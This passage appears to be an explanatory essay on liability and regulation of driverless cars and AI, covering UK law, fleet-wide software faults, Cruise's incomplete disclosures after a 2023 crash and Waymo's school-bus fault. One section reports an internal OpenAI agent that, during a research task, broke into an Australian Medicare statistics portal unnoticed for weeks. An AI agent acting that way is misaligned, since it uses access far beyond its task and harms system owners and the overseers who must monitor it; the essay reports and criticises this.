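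She could also sue the maker. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, she would have to prove that the robot was defective, but not that the maker was careless. Burton and colleagues explain that the Act may not cover software delivered over the internet. It also gives the maker a defence if the defect appeared after the sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Union has since dealt with some of these problems in its revised Product Liability Directive, which does not bind Britain. The directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and covers defects that a maker's own updates introduce.

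The liability gap also creates a bad incentive, because a hospital could cut its legal costs by replacing porters with robots even if the robots injured more visitors. Burton and colleagues would treat the robot as a person only for the purpose of making its user pay. The hospital would then be equally liable whether a porter or a robot hit a visitor. But the hospital can't correct the software itself, so it would need a contract that let it recover the money from the maker.

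The gap did not affect the woman in San Francisco, because Cruise had both developed the driving system and run the service. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would make the car's insurer pay first, and the insurer could then pursue whoever was at fault. That Act covers only road vehicles, so it would not help the hospital visitor.

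### A named company

A company could address both gaps by accepting responsibility in advance. Nobody would then have to work out after a crash which engineer had enough control or foresight to be held responsible. British law already does something similar for nuclear sites, whose operators must pay for radiation damage whoever was at fault.

Section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies this idea to driving. Ministers must set requirements to ensure that every authorised vehicle always has an "authorised self-driving entity". This entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if the car drives badly while it is driving itself. Vehicles that travel with nobody in charge also need a licensed operator, as the law firm SHMA explains, so two companies may be responsible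 for different parts of a robotaxi's safety.

The entity can lose money as well as its authorisation. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can order it to remedy losses that other road users suffer when it breaks a requirement. The Act also makes it a crime for the entity to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require. The government aims to have the whole scheme working in 2027, according to Carrilho.

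A named company fills the liability gap better than the responsibility gap. It can pay and change its software, but it can't feel remorse, and shareholders who knew nothing about the fault may bear the fine. It can also go out of business while its vehicles are still on the road. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides a special procedure for withdrawing an authorisation when the responsible entity no longer exists.

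### One fault in every copy

Copies of the same software share their faults. To see the effect of this, suppose a city has 3,000 human drivers, each with a 1% chance of habitually driving past stopped school buses. The city also has 3,000 driverless cars that all run the same software, and this year's release has a 1% chance of having the same fault. Any person or car with the fault illegally passes a bus once every 100 days on average.

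| | 3,000 people | 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number with the fault | 30 | 30 |
| What usually happens | 20 to 40 people have it | No car has it |
| Worst case | Slightly more than 40 people, in all but freak years | All 3,000 cars have it |
| Illegal passes per day in that case | Fewer than 1 | 30 |

The averages are equal, but the software has a small chance of a very bad result. If a company issued a release every month, each with a 1% chance of such a fault, it would have about an 11% chance of at least one bad release in a year.

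On the other hand, a company can correct every copy of its software at once, whereas the police would have to catch each of the 30 or so bad drivers separately. If nobody corrects those drivers, they will pass about 110 buses illegally in a year. If the software has the fault and the company corrects it after 10 days, its cars will have passed 300 buses illegally. Since there is only a 1% chance of the fault, the average is 3 illegal passes a year. If the correction takes a whole year, the average rises to about 110, the same as for the human drivers.

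Copying software across a fleet is therefore an advantage only if somebody finds the fault quickly and the correction works. Waymo sent an update to more than 3,000 cars to correct how they behaved around school buses, but some of them kept passing stopped buses.

### What Cruise told the regulators

How quickly a regulator can act on a shared fault depends largely on what the company tells it. On 3 October 2023, the day after the San Francisco collision, Cruise staff briefed officials from several agencies. They tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman. According to Fortune (2024), they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) reports that two people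 familiar with the video thought the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise showed journalists an incomplete version because it was intent on shifting blame to the driver who had hit the woman first.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the dragging and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision.

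Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. By Cruise's account, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead officials in the 3 October briefings. The firm did criticise the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, GM, and that the firm's report contained almost nothing about dealings between the two companies.

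Cruise had also sent written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and the first ones left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, and California's utilities regulator had fined it $112,500. The fines were small for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

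Without the dragging, it looked as though another driver had caused the crash and the robotaxi could not have avoided it. An official who accepted that account would have had no reason to examine the software, even though any other Cruise car could also have dragged someone. A safety case written by the same people would have been no more reliable than their briefings. Habli and colleagues argue that the greatest strength of safety cases is the mindset behind them, which encourages people to deal with safety openly and continually. A regulator would find it much harder to require that mindset than to require a written safety case.

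### A breach disclosed three months late

Late disclosure is also a problem with general-purpose AI. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working on a task about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts tabled in parliament:

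| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

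For up to 54 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It found the breach only by searching back through billions of training and test runs. It then waited at least another 29 days before telling the Australian government. OpenAI said it wanted time to investigate so it could give a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The government caused some of the remaining delay, although OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

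The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. But the hole in the portal stayed open throughout, and someone malicious could have used it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its own response. It also blocked live internet access for every agent working in the research environments concerned.

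Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that don't report security incidents quickly or don't allow independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government review also suggested making it an offence for a company to develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would avoid much of the responsibility gap, because prosecutors would not have to find a person who had controlled the model. None of this is law yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty to report and sets no start date.

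### What regulators need

A duty to report needs a trigger that the company doesn't choose. OpenAI judged a fourth Australian incident not serious enough to disclose because, by its own criterion, the agent's access "seemed consistent with public access". A duty that covered only crashes would have missed Waymo's school-bus violations, which injured nobody. The deadline should run from when the company first suspects a problem, with a short preliminary report and a fuller one later. Under that rule, OpenAI could have warned Australia in August and kept investigating. The report should also go to a named official who is expected to read it that day.

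Cruise had to file reports by set deadlines and still left out the most important fact, so regulators need the underlying data too. After a serious incident, a robotaxi company should have to preserve the complete video, the sensor records and the software version, and give regulators copies. Playing them the video over a bad connection is not enough. There also have to be people who can interpret the data. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in his government's plan.

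Finally, regulators need the power to suspend a machine before they have proved what went wrong, and the company needs a right of appeal. The British Act provides for both. Permission can also expire regularly unless the developer gives fresh evidence, as in the proposals for renewable clinical licences.

Suspending a whole fleet can do harm, however, if the fleet is safer than the people who would replace it. Judging by Waymo's record, suspending its fleet for a month would lead to about 50 extra injury crashes if human drivers took over all its miles. A hospital that depended on a suspended model might have nobody to do the model's work.

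Regulators should therefore be able to suspend a single software version, or to stop the cars from driving on one kind of road or at certain hours. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, until it had fixed the school-bus fault. Waymo refused, and the district had no power to make it comply.
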